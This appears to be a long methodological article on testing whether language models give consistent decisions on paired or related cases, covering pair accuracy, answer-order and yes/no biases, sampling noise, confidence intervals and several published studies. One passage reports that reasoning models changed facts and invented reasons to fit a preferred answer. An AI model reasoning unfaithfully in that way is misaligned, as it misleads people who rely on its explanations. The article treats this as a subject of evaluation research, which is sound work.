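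The main part of the benchmark contains 7,800 computer-generated cases of 13 kinds, such as deciding whether an access request is allowed or whether a booking clashes with another. The cases come in groups of two or more with different right answers, and usually only one decisive detail changes within a group. In one pair, a customer wants a product whose price plus shipping is less than 500.84 Swedish kronor. Shipping costs 24.03 kronor in one version and 24.05 in the other, which moves the total from 500.83 to 500.85. For each kind, someone who had not read the program that generated the cases wrote a second program to solve them, and its answers matched all the reference answers.

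The benchmark's main score, "pair accuracy", is the both-correct rate extended to larger groups, so a model that answers "yes" to both versions of the shipping case scores zero.

Guessing evenly between two options gets both cases in a pair right 25% of the time. With three cases and three options each, it gets all three right once in 27 tries on average. The chance baseline averages 16.1% over the 13 kinds of case. A guesser that answers "yes" with probability a gets both cases in a yes-and-no pair right with probability a(1 − a), which falls from 25% at a = 0.5 to 9% at a = 0.9. Favoring one answer therefore lowers the chance of success on these pairs, although it raises chance agreement on same-decision pairs.

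| Decision model | Accuracy | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SL-27B AutoThink | 94.0% | 86.9% |
| Perplexity Decider | 83.4% | 70.1% |
| Kev 27B | 70.6% | 44.2% |
| Clef 27B | 60.0% | 24.9% |
| Decision 3.0 d3-edge | 41.1% | 3.5% |
| Even guessing | 39.6% | 16.1% |

The lowest-scoring model, d3-edge, is slightly more accurate than guessing but gets far fewer whole groups right, as we would expect from a model that tends to give the same answer throughout a group. Of the 40 decision models, 19 had a pair accuracy below the guessing baseline, although some of these couldn't process the longer cases and lost points for missing answers. The top-scoring model comes from StartLux, the company that built the benchmark.

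A model can have low pair accuracy even when the decisive detail changes its probabilities. In the shipping example, Perplexity Decider gave "yes" a probability of 0.86 in the affordable version and 0.84 in the other. The probability moved in the right direction but stayed above 0.5, so the model answered "yes" both times. On pairs with two options, Clef 27B gave "yes" a higher probability in the case where it was correct 78.6% of the time, but got both answers right in only 25.0% of pairs, the same as guessing. Moving the cut-off from 0.5 to the best single value raised this only to 30.6%, even though Zhuang and colleagues chose that value using the test answers. The model's tendency to favor one answer evidently varies from one kind of case to another.

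Models fail other pairs because the arithmetic is hard. On pairs like the shipping example, where the total price decides the answer, four models that answer without step-by-step reasoning each had a pair accuracy of at most 5%, while AutoThink, which can reason first, reached 57%. To measure a model's tendency to give one answer, a tester should therefore check whether the failed pairs mostly contain two acceptances or two refusals, and include some pairs that need no arithmetic.

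A model can also pass many opposite-decision pairs with an incomplete rule. In cases about whether a request to a software tool is valid, checking only the tool's technical specification, without reading what the user asked for, gives 91.7% accuracy. An insurance model that gets both versions of the bicycle claim right may still count from the event for floods, so the test also needs the bicycle and cellar pair.

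### Scoring acceptances and refusals separately

When one decision is rare, the agreement rate mostly reflects agreement on the common one. The newsletter *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) cites Cicchetti and Feinstein's suggestion that researchers may want to look at agreement on positive and negative answers separately.

Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, do this with two overlap measures. They studied probes, which are methods for judging whether a language model knows the answer to a question. A probe either accepts a question, meaning that the model seems to know the answer, or rejects it. For pairs of claims, the same measures are:

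accept overlap = pairs with both accepted / pairs with at least one accepted

decline overlap = pairs with both declined / pairs with at least one declined

One probe adds "none of the above" to a multiple-choice question and rejects the question if the model picks that option, taking the choice as a sign that the model doesn't know the answer. Zhao and colleagues ran it on the small model Mistral-7B, then repeated the test with extra spaces inserted into the questions. The verdict was the same on 93% of questions. The overlap between runs was 92% for accepted questions but only 25% for rejected ones. For 1,000 questions, these figures imply about 70 changed verdicts and only about 23 questions rejected both times. Someone using the probe to find gaps in the model's knowledge would therefore get largely different lists from the two runs, despite the 93% agreement.

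The insurance model with 88% agreement and a 10% accept rate has the same problem. Its decline overlap is 87.5% (84 of the 96 pairs with at least one decline), but its accept overlap is 25% (4 of the 16 pairs with at least one accept). For the 2014 NeurIPS papers, the overlap was 70% for rejections and 34% for acceptances.

These figures should be compared with chance. A model that accepted 10% of claims at random would have an accept overlap of about 5% and a decline overlap of about 82%, so the insurance model's accept overlap of 25% is well above chance, while its decline overlap of 87.5% is only slightly above. The overlap for the rarer decision is also calculated from very few pairs, 16 in this case. Cortes and Lawrence describe the same weakness in the share of accepted papers that a second committee would have rejected. Although 166 papers completed the experiment, the figure for Committee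 1 is calculated from the 43 it accepted, so its standard error is about 8 percentage points.

### Weiss and Shanteau's ratio

David Weiss and James Shanteau faced a similar problem when assessing human experts in fields where nobody could supply the right answers. A judge who gives every case the same rating is perfectly consistent but has no expertise. In *Empirical Assessment of Expertise* (2003), they therefore divided a judge's discrimination between different cases by the judge's inconsistency on equivalent ones:

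ratio = discrimination / inconsistency

To apply this to paired cases, we can score each acceptance as 1 and each refusal as 0. Discrimination is then the variance between pairs, and inconsistency is the variance within them, both calculated as in a standard analysis of variance. A model that decides at random has a ratio of discrimination to inconsistency of about 1, whatever its accept rate. With 88% agreement, the ratio is about 2.0 at an accept rate of 10% and 7.4 at 50%. If a model refuses every case, both variances are zero and the ratio is undefined. A single acceptance in 100 pairs brings the ratio to 1, the same as for random decisions.

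For accept-or-decline answers, this version of the ratio adds nothing to Scott's pi. In a large test it equals (1 + pi) / (1 − pi), so the two rank models in the same order. The ratio is more useful when a model gives a score or probability. For example, a model might give the bicycle and cellar claims acceptance probabilities of 0.86 and 0.84, and two late claims 0.62 and 0.60. It would accept all four, but the ratio would reflect the clear difference between the late claims and the others.

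The ratio can't show whether a model makes the right distinctions. A model that reversed every correct decision would have the same ratio as a perfect one. So would a model that accepted every claim below £1,000 and rejected the rest, if the two claims in each pair were always on the same side of £1,000.

### Leaning towards a word

A model's accept rate may partly reflect how the tester asks the question, but the corrections so far assume it reflects only how the model judges claims. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that language models tended to answer "no" to moral questions even when rewording the question reversed what "no" meant.

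One of their experiments used everyday dilemmas modelled on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and asked both about doing something and about not doing it. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5). A further experiment suggested that the bias came from training models to be chatbots. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had the bias, but neither the original pretrained model nor a version trained on data from psychology experiments did.

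This bias can raise or lower an agreement rate, depending on how the tester words the questions. Suppose a model decides 12 of 20 pairs correctly and answers "no" to both questions in the other 8, which are too hard for it. If the tester asks "Should the insurer accept this claim?" every time, the model's decisions match in all 20 pairs. If the tester instead asks "Should the insurer decline this claim?" for the second case in each pair, two "no" answers mean one refusal and one acceptance, so the 8 hard pairs become splits and agreement falls to 60%. A strict model, which declines doubtful claims however the tester asks, would answer "no" and then "yes" in the hard pairs, and its agreement would stay at 100%.

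Cheung and colleagues also found a preference for inaction. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant leaving things as they were. An insurer's instructions can create a similar difference by setting which decision requires action. The model has to act to decline a claim if the system pays claims by default, but has to act to accept one if the system pays only after approval. Reversing the question wouldn't reveal this preference, so the tester would have to vary the default as well.

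Models can also lean towards answering "yes". In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of reversed comparisons, such as "Does Buffalo have larger area than Lota?" and "Does Lota have larger area than Buffalo?" Exactly one answer in each pair should be "yes". They built 7,400 such pairs from items that were close in value and collected ten answers to each question. The models reasoned step by step before each answer.

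A pair counted only if the share of right answers differed by at least 50 percentage points between its two questions, and only if the right answer to the weaker question went against the model's general lean toward "yes" or "no" on similar questions. By this strict standard, the share of pairs that counted ranged from 3.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget to 19.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, among the leading models. A later version of the paper gives lower rates. The models often changed the facts they gave to fit the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared the release dates of two films, it answered "yes" in all 25 attempts at one question and in 23 of 25 at its reverse, and it gave different dates for one of the films. Further checks showed that it could not reliably give that film's release date.

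Each lean applied to one type of comparison, so a tester can't measure a model's preference for "yes" once and subtract it everywhere. Reasoning longer didn't reliably help. With a budget of 64,000 tokens (pieces of text) instead of 1,024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the pattern in 551 pairs, or 7.4%. With the smaller budget it often responded that it lacked the information, but with the larger one it sometimes invented a reason to answer.

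### Leaning towards a position

The order and labels of the options can have a similar effect. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' moral judgments were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". If every prompt lists "accept" before "decline", a preference for the first option looks like leniency and raises agreement.

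Recent decision models are less sensitive to option order, but it still changes some of their answers. When Zhuang and colleagues reordered the options in an earlier version of their benchmark, the 11 models they compared changed between 0.3% and 8.2% of their answers. Pair accuracy moved by at most 0.7 points, because the changes mostly cancelled out.

Clef 27B changed only 0.3% of its answers, but it seems to strongly favour finding fault, wherever that option appears on the list. It was right on 76.7% of cases with a planted problem, such as a broken rule, but on only 32.7% of cases without one. A test can reveal this bias by including enough cases with nothing wrong, but not by shuffling the options.

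A tester can control for a model's preference for the first or second option by using the same order for both claims in half the pairs and opposite orders in the other half, and by listing "accept" first in half the prompts of each kind. A model that always picks the first option then gives matching answers in every same-order pair and different answers in every opposite-order pair. Its agreement rate and accept rate are both 50%, and Scott's pi is 0. The difference in agreement rate between the two halves shows how much the order matters. If the insurer uses a single order for real claims, though, any preference for a position will affect every decision in the same direction.

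## Random variation and the number of pairs needed

A model may accept the bicycle claim in one conversation and decline the identical claim in the next, even with the options in a fixed order. Language models normally choose each word at random, favouring likelier words, so a close decision can go either way. A single mismatch between the bicycle and cellar claims may therefore come from this randomness rather than from treating thefts and floods differently.

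### Telling noise from a difference in treatment

Suppose the model accepts the bicycle claim with probability p and the cellar claim with probability q, and each conversation is independent of the others. Then:

self-agreement on the bicycle = p² + (1 − p)²

self-agreement on the cellar = q² + (1 − q)²

agreement between the two = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Averaging the two self-agreement rates and subtracting the agreement between the cases gives:

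average self-agreement − agreement = ½(p − q)² + ½(q − p)² = (p − q)²

The gap is zero when the model treats the two claims identically, and it grows as the acceptance probabilities move apart:

| p | q | Average self-agreement | Agreement between the cases | (p − q)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 66% | 50% | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 |

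The first row is the earlier model that splits 18% of pairs by chance. In the second row, self-agreement is 82% on the bicycle and 50% on the cellar, so noise alone would leave an average of 66%. The observed consistency is 50%, a gap of 16 points, because the model accepts the cellar claim less often. The third model accepts or rejects every claim at random with equal probability. Its gap is also zero, like the first model's, so a small gap is evidence of stable rules only if self-agreement is high.

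The gap can distinguish models with the same agreement rate. Suppose one model accepts every claim with probability 0.9, and another always makes the same decision on a given claim but treats the two claims differently in 18 of 100 pairs. Both have an agreement rate of 82%, but the average gap is 0 for the first and 0.18 for the second. Chance determines which customers the first model rejects, while the second rejects customers because of something in their claims.

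Jiang and Zhai found that GPT-4.1's answers agreed 96.4% of the time on repeated prompts and 87.9% of the time on reworded pairs. If the repeats covered both wordings equally, a rough calculation of this kind gives an average squared difference of about 0.085, so random variation explains less than a third of the mismatches.

### Estimating the difference from a few runs

A tester can't observe p and q directly, but can put each claim to the model n times and record the share of acceptances, x̄ for the bicycle and ȳ for the cellar. The obvious estimate of (p − q)² is (x̄ − ȳ)², which is too high on average. The two shares can differ by chance even when p and q are equal, and squaring makes every such difference positive. If p and q are both 0.9, the true value is 0, but the estimate averages 0.018 with ten runs per claim and 0.09 with two.

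The AI researcher Caspar Oesterheld describes a correction in a blog post about whether consistency tracks competence at philosophy:

estimate = (x̄ − ȳ)² − (Var X + Var Y)/n

Var X and Var Y are the variances of single answers to the two cases, with acceptance scored as 1 and refusal as 0. The subtracted term equals the average amount by which the obvious estimate is too high. If each case has at least two answers, the tester can estimate both variances from the same answers, dividing by n − 1 as usual. For accept-or-decline decisions, the corrected estimate equals average self-agreement minus agreement between the two cases, as long as no answer is compared with itself.

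For example, if the model accepts the bicycle claim in 9 runs out of 10 and the cellar claim in 5, the obvious estimate of the squared difference is 0.16 and the corrected one is 0.12. If it accepts them in 9 and 8 runs, the obvious estimate is 0.01, and subtracting the correction of 0.028 gives −0.018. The corrected estimate has to be negative sometimes, even though a squared difference can't be, because when the true value is 0, estimates that are too high must be balanced by some below 0 for the average to be right. A tester should average over all the pairs before interpreting the result, and shouldn't replace negative values with zero, since that would bring the upward bias back.

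Oesterheld applied the formula to scores between 0 and 1 that models gave to critiques and to 398 reworded versions of them. He collected 20 to 40 answers for each version, taking more from models whose scores varied more.

He also divided the result by the variance of the model's scores over the whole dataset. Otherwise a model could look consistent by giving everything nearly the same score, which some of his randomly generated prompts encouraged. The same problem arises with claims. A model that accepts 4% of theft claims and no flood claims has the same squared difference between acceptance rates, 0.0016, as one that accepts 54% of theft claims and 50% of flood claims, even though only the second treats the two types of claim almost alike. If theft and flood claims are equally common, dividing by the variance of all decisions gives 0.082 for the first model and 0.006 for the second.

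Dividing by the overall variance can also distort the comparison, as Oesterheld acknowledges, because a model can increase that variance without treating equivalent cases any more alike. Suppose models A and B both score the bicycle claim 0.62 and the cellar claim 0.58. Model A scores half of the remaining claims 0 and half 1, while model B scores half 0.3 and half 0.7. Their overall variances are about 0.25 and 0.04, so model A's inconsistency looks about six times smaller, although both models treated the pair in the same way.

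### Why temperature 0 doesn't solve the problem

The temperature setting controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At temperature 0, it always chooses the most likely word, so a tester might use that setting to try to remove the noise.

For one-word decisions, this setting makes the model always accept a claim if its probability of acceptance is above 0.5 and always refuse it if the probability is below 0.5. A model with p = 0.9 and q = 0.55 accepts both claims every time, which hides a real difference in treatment. A model with p = 0.51 and q = 0.49 accepts the first claim and refuses the second every time, although it treats them almost identically. Self-agreement is 100% in both examples, yet any trivial rewording that moves a probability from 0.51 to 0.49 reverses the decision.

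*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature merely to reduce noise. In one example, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At normal temperature, the variance of a single answer is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from random variation in the answers. At temperature 0, the variance is still 1/4, but all of it comes from differences between questions, so asking each question again can't reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score, which rises from 67% to 75% if the chances are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1.

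When a model answers without reasoning first, Miller recommends reading the probabilities of the possible answers. Otherwise, Miller recommends asking each question several times. An insurer that will run its model at temperature 0 should still test it at that setting, because that setting will produce the decisions its customers receive.

The tester should repeat each case even at temperature 0. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, reports that outputs still vary at that setting. One cause is that providers process requests in batches. The guidance mainly covers tests of what models can do and leaves out tests of how they tend to behave, but batching affects both.

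### How much models vary on identical questions

Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, put 100 short puzzles to eight models several times each. In one, the user has to return a rental car to an agency across the street and asks whether to walk or drive. The first two columns of figures below come from Tang, and the last follows from the totals:

| Model | Accuracy over all runs | Right on every run | Puzzles with both right and wrong answers |
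|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 80.3% | 74.0% | 10 to 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58.0% | 25 to 42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63.0% | 12 to 23 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 39.7% | 24.0% | 24 to 47 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was more accurate than GPT-5.4 but was right every time on fewer puzzles. Tang calls the share of puzzles a model gets right on every run "consistency", although it also requires the answers to be correct. All eight models got the same three puzzles wrong on every run.

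The paper describes ten runs per puzzle, but its totals of 300 answers per model imply three. The number of runs greatly affects this measure, because a model with a 90% chance of being right on each run gets all three runs right 73% of the time, but all ten right only 35% of the time.

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked each question ten times and counted an answer as steady if the model gave it at least nine times. The figures below are for a general-knowledge test with four options per question, and come from the later conference version, *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* (2026), which corrects some errors:

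| Model | Temperature | Questions with a steady answer | Average accuracy | Standard deviation of accuracy between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 53% | 59.0% | 0.4 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.0 | 11% | 42.8% | 0.6 points |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 79% | 64.5% | 0.2 points |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 50% | 61.6% | 0.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 98% | 80.5% | 0.1 points |
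| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 94% | 80.5% | 0.1 points |

At temperature 1.0, Llama 3 8B gave a steady answer to only 11% of the questions, yet its overall accuracy barely changed between runs because the changes cancelled out. An agreement rate can also stay stable between runs even if different pairs get mismatched decisions each time. A tester who repeats a test and gets 80% again has therefore learned little about whether individual claimants would get the same decision.

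The larger models gave much steadier answers, although Pinhanez and colleagues warn that they may have memorized some of the questions. Steady answers were often wrong. On a medical exam, BioMistral-7B gave steady answers to 75% of the questions at temperature 0.3, but only 34% of those answers were correct. The threshold also allows considerable variation, since a model that accepts a claim with probability 0.9 will give the same decision at least nine times in 74% of sets of ten runs.

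### Requiring more than two decisions to match

Tests that require every decision in a larger group to match produce lower scores, even from an equally steady model. Suppose a model gives its usual decision on each variant of a case with probability 0.9, independently of the others:

| Variants in the group | Share of groups in which all decisions match |
|---|---|
| 2 | 82% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 5 | 59% |
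| 10 | 35% |

*Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* reports scores of 57.4% to 69.2% for groups of five. On the same assumptions, a model scoring in this range would give its usual choice 89% to 93% of the time, and its answers would agree on 81% to 87% of pairs.

This conversion is only approximate because groups differ in difficulty. If a model always gives its usual decision in half the groups and gives it 80% of the time in the other half, the average is still 90%, but all five decisions match in 66% of groups rather than 59%. Reporting the average agreement over all pairs within each group is safer, since this average doesn't fall merely because the groups are larger. For example, when four of five decisions match, 6 of the 10 pairs match.

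### The margin of error on an agreement rate

The usual 95% confidence interval for an agreement rate a measured on n independent pairs, following Miller's formula, is:

a ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n)

The part under the square root sign, with the root taken, is the standard error. A method that produces 95% intervals should capture the true rate in about 95% of tests. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a free software library for comparing models, uses the Wilson interval instead, which is more reliable for small tests and for rates near 0% or 100%. For an observed agreement rate of 80%:

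| Pairs | Simple interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 62% to 98% | 58% to 92% |
| 50 | 69% to 91% | 67% to 89% |
| 200 | 74% to 86% | 74% to 85% |
| 1,000 | 78% to 82% | 77% to 82% |

The 16 matches out of 20 in the running example are therefore compatible with a true rate from 58% to 92%. If all 50 pairs in a test match, the simple formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies certainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%.

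The uncertainty that the interval should cover depends on what the tester wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on all the similar questions the tester could have asked. The model that always splits the same 18 pairs out of 100 will score exactly 82% whenever the tester repeats those pairs, so there is no uncertainty about its score on that set. An insurer that wants to know about future claims needs the wider interval, because the model's score on other pairs is still uncertain.

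Repeating the same pairs narrows that interval only to the extent that its width comes from randomness in the model's answers. Ten runs of 50 pairs are as informative as 500 different pairs for the model that accepts every claim with probability 0.9, but no more informative than one run for the model whose answers never change between runs. In Miller's example with evenly spread difficulty, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but more answers can never reduce it by more than two thirds.

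NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Keller and colleagues, shows that the balance between repeating questions and adding new ones depends on the task. A set of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. The models answered each table question more consistently, but their performance varied more between table questions. Repeating questions would therefore help more on the argument task, while adding questions would help more on the table task.

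### Pairs built from the same rule

The formulas above assume that the pairs are independent. But a model that misreads the 30-day clause may split many of the pairs built on it, so twenty such pairs contain much less information than twenty pairs built on different rules.

Suppose a test has 200 pairs, 20 for each of 10 rules. The model gives matching decisions on every pair for eight rules and splits every pair for the other two. Its agreement rate is 80%, and the simple formula gives a standard error of 2.8 points. But all 20 pairs for a rule have the same result, so the test has in effect only ten observations, and a calculation that allows for this gives 12.6 points.

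Real tests are less extreme, but the correction can still be large. Miller found that it tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but added only about 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

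A tester can allow for shared rules by resampling whole rules:

1. Draw 10 rules at random from the 10 in the test, putting each one back before the next draw.
2. Take all 20 pairs of each drawn rule, counting them twice if the rule comes up twice.
3. Calculate the agreement rate for this artificial test.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Chandrahas's library does this for any kind of group. Pairs that share a case, such as two pairs that both use the original bicycle claim, also need to stay together. With only a few rules, the interval tends to be too narrow, and with one rule the method can't produce an interval. A test of the 30-day clause alone can measure how the model handles that clause, but it can't be used to estimate how the model handles the rest of the handbook.

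It therefore helps to spread the pairs over many rules. If the correlation between matches within a rule is 0.2, then 200 pairs from 10 rules give about as much information as 42 independent pairs, while 200 pairs from 100 rules give about as much as 167.

### When the splits favour one side

If a model treats thefts and floods alike, its random splits should favour each about equally often. McNemar's test checks whether the imbalance is too large to be chance. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model accepts only the theft, and c the number in which it accepts only the flood. Pairs with matching decisions don't count. The test statistic is:

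(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Suppose the model splits 40 of 200 pairs, accepting only the theft in 29 and only the flood in 11. The statistic is 17²/40, or 7.2, well above the usual threshold of 3.84. A model that favoured neither side would produce an imbalance this large less than 1% of the time.

With fewer than 25 splits, Chandrahas's library instead calculates the exact probability, as for a run of coin tosses. If all 4 splits in a 20-pair test favour the theft, a result this one-sided would happen by chance 12.5% of the time, so it is weak evidence of bias. At least 6 splits, all in the same direction, are needed to bring the probability below 5%. The model that counts from the discovery for thefts and from the event for floods produced ten splits, all in favour of the theft. A result this one-sided would happen by chance only 0.2% of the time.

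The test can't detect differences in treatment that cancel out. If a model always favours the claim with the larger loss, and the theft is the larger loss in half the pairs, the splits will be balanced and the test will find no difference. The estimate of (p − q)² would still reveal the problem, because squaring keeps opposite differences from cancelling.

McNemar's test also assumes that pairs are independent, which they may not be when several share a rule. In that case, the tester can instead choose rules at random, reverse the direction of all their splits, and recalculate the imbalance. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often the imbalance is at least as large as the real one.

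### Comparing two models

Testers should give both models the same pairs and compare the results pair by pair. Suppose that, of 200 pairs, both models decide the two cases alike in 152, only model A does in 20, only model B does in 8, and neither does in 20. The agreement rates are 86% for A and 80% for B. Treating these as two separate tests gives a difference of 6 points with an interval from −1.3 to 13.3, so the models might be equally consistent. The paired calculation uses the difference between the models on each pair, scored as 1, 0 or −1, and gives an interval from 0.9 to 11.1.

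The gain arises because pairs that are easy or hard for both models drop out of the comparison. It may be small for splits caused by surface cues, since in *The Illusion of Robustness* extra text disrupted mostly different questions for each model. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method to more than two models.

A ranking of many models needs a further correction, because some differences will look convincing by chance. Chandrahas reanalysed the published accuracy of nine models on a test of 14,042 questions. After he corrected for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant. He had only overall scores, so he couldn't use the paired method, which might have confirmed more of the gaps. Most paired-case tests are far smaller, and a ranking based on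 differences of two or three points in agreement would be much less reliable.

A tester can calculate the number of pairs needed from the precision required. Estimating an agreement rate of about 80% to within 10 points takes about 60 independent pairs, and to within 5 points about 250. Comparing two models can take more. If one model gives matching decisions and the other does not on 14% of pairs, as in the example above, a test needs about 300 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference in agreement rate, and about 1,200 for a 3-point difference.

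When new pairs are hard to write, running the existing pairs more times can partly compensate for having too few. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, increasing the answers per question from 1 to 10 reduces the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to about 7.5 points. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also recommends several runs per item, and suggests starting with a small trial to limit costs. The trial would also give a first estimate of self-agreement, which would indicate whether to spend the budget on repeats or on new pairs.

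## What tests of language models and people have found

Published figures for how often language models decide related cases the same way range from below 60% to almost 99%. Some of that variation is due to differences between the models, but much of it is due to differences between the tests. Swapping a claimant's name changes a case far less than replacing a theft with a flood, and five decisions are less likely to all match than two.

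### New stories for the same dilemma

PRISM, the benchmark behind *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, is the published test most like the bicycle and cellar pair. Each prompt specifies two values, such as security and universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and of nature), along with a field of work, the severity of the consequences and a deadline. The model invents a dilemma that fits this description and chooses one of the two values. It does this five times for each description, with a new story each time.

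All five choices matched in 57.4% to 69.2% of the groups, depending on the model. When the models received an identical prompt again three to four weeks later, they repeated their choice 91.7% to 98.6% of the time. The study's author concludes that the new stories cause most of the mismatches and that random variation causes only a few.

The two ranges aren't directly comparable, because one is for groups of five choices and the other is for pairs. If random variation were the only cause of mismatches, a model with those retest rates would match on all five choices in about 80% to 97% of groups. The observed rates are clearly lower, so the conclusion still holds, although the gap is smaller than it looks. The tests also ran at temperature 0, so some mismatches could come from near-ties rather than from details in the stories that the model treats as reasons.

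A more serious problem is that the models wrote their own cases, and the design doesn't ensure that the five stories deserve the same choice. A model might imagine a minor security lapse in one story and a terrorist attack in the next, and it would then be right to choose differently. It might also slant every story towards the value it already prefers, which would raise its score. Since each model judged its own stories, a ranking of the eight models partly reflects differences in the stories they wrote.

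A smaller problem is that the paper's dates leave no time for a retest three weeks after the first test. The paper gives 9 and 10 April 2026 as the access dates for two of the models and 10 April as the end of the study period. The consistency figures also cover only four of the benchmark's seven fields of work.

PRISM also shows how much a score depends on which cases the test's author considers alike. In dilemmas about defence, six of the eight models chose security in at least 95% of the cases that offered it. All eight chose security more often in urgent decisions than in long-term ones, by 2.6 to 21.4 percentage points. The five stories in a group share a field and a time frame, so these differences don't lower the score. An author who paired a defence dilemma with one about a school would probably record many more mismatches, and would have to argue that the two call for the same choice.

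### The same act under a different argument

In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) kept each story fixed and changed the argument that came with it. In one of their four stories, a woman with dementia asks every morning for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. Each story came with nine questions, of which three appealed to duties, three to consequences and three to the character of the person deciding. Three small open models answered in free text. Human annotators and agents based on Google's Gemini translated the answers into formal logic, and the researchers then looked for contradictions between answers to questions of the same type.

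One study's abstract reports contradiction rates of up to 78%. That figure comes from the dementia story, where 7 of the 9 pairs produced contradictions when the questions appealed to duties. Across the whole study, the results tables show 19 contradictions in 108 pairs, or about 18%.

Even the lower figure is hard to interpret. One question about the mother is whether it is morally correct to lie to her, given that lying violates a duty to tell the truth. Another is whether it is morally correct to tell her the truth, given that this would put a rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. The questions are about opposite acts, so a "yes" to one would fit well with a "no" to the other.

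Llama-3.1-8B gave neither answer. It said the first question depended on motives and consequences, and the second on weighing honesty against harm. Nokhiz and colleagues counted this as a conflict because the two logical formulas were not equivalent, but many readers would see the same cautious opinion worded two ways. The study also collected only one answer to each prompt, so it can't separate the effect of the argument from random variation.

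### A job offer and an asset sale

A working paper from the US Federal Reserve comes closer to testing a decision rule, because the decisions are plain acceptances and refusals and a stable rule can be derived from an economic model. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) told language models to act as an unemployed worker who wants to maximize lifetime income. Each day the worker gets one job offer at a stated wage w, and can either accept it and earn that wage every day from then on, or decline it, collect a benefit b and see another offer the next day. The worker also has a fixed chance of dying in any period.

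The worker should accept if

w / (1 − β) ≥ b + βV

Here β is the value of a dollar tomorrow as a fraction of a dollar today, after allowing for the risk of death, and V is the expected value of tomorrow's offer. The left side is the value of earning w forever, and the right side is the value of waiting. Since the right side doesn't depend on today's offer, a worker who follows the formula accepts every wage above a single cut-off.

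Cook and colleagues gave each model a range of offers, holding the other numbers constant, and checked whether a cut-off described its decisions. They counted a cut-off if the model went wrong less than half the time on each side of it. Gemma 3, the largest model in this experiment at 27 billion parameters, had a cut-off almost every time. Mistral v0.3, the smallest at 7 billion, accepted nearly every offer. Two versions of Phi 4 trained to reason step by step were less regular than the ordinary version. Nearly all the models sometimes accepted a wage below the unemployment benefit, which no value of β can justify.

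The researchers then retold the problem as the sale of a good or of a financial asset that pays a dividend. They did this because many models had recognized the job search as a textbook problem. The mathematics is the same in each version, so the retellings are same-decision pairs in all but name. These are the estimated cut-offs in an otherwise average scenario, calculated from the paper's regression results:

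| Model | Cut-off when selling an asset | Cut-off when looking for a job |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 218 | 233 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 188 | 230 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 198 | 219 |
| OLMo 2 | 245 | 213 |
| Phi 4 | 220 | 199 |

Mistral Small 3.1 would typically accept an offer of 210 for the asset but decline the same figure as a wage. Phi 4 would do the opposite. Both models follow a fairly regular rule within each story, but the rule changes with the story, as with the insurance model that counts from discovery for thefts and from the event for floods. The estimates may understate the problem because they leave out every scenario in which a model had no clear cut-off. They cover 1,080 scenarios for Gemma 3 but only 226 for OLMo 2.

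The models usually separated good offers from bad ones at a clear cut-off, but no fixed degree of patience explained where the cut-offs fell. Cook and colleagues calculated the β (degree of patience, on a scale from 0 to 1) that would explain each cut-off. For a single model and a single story, these values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 to 0.3.

### Emotional appeals

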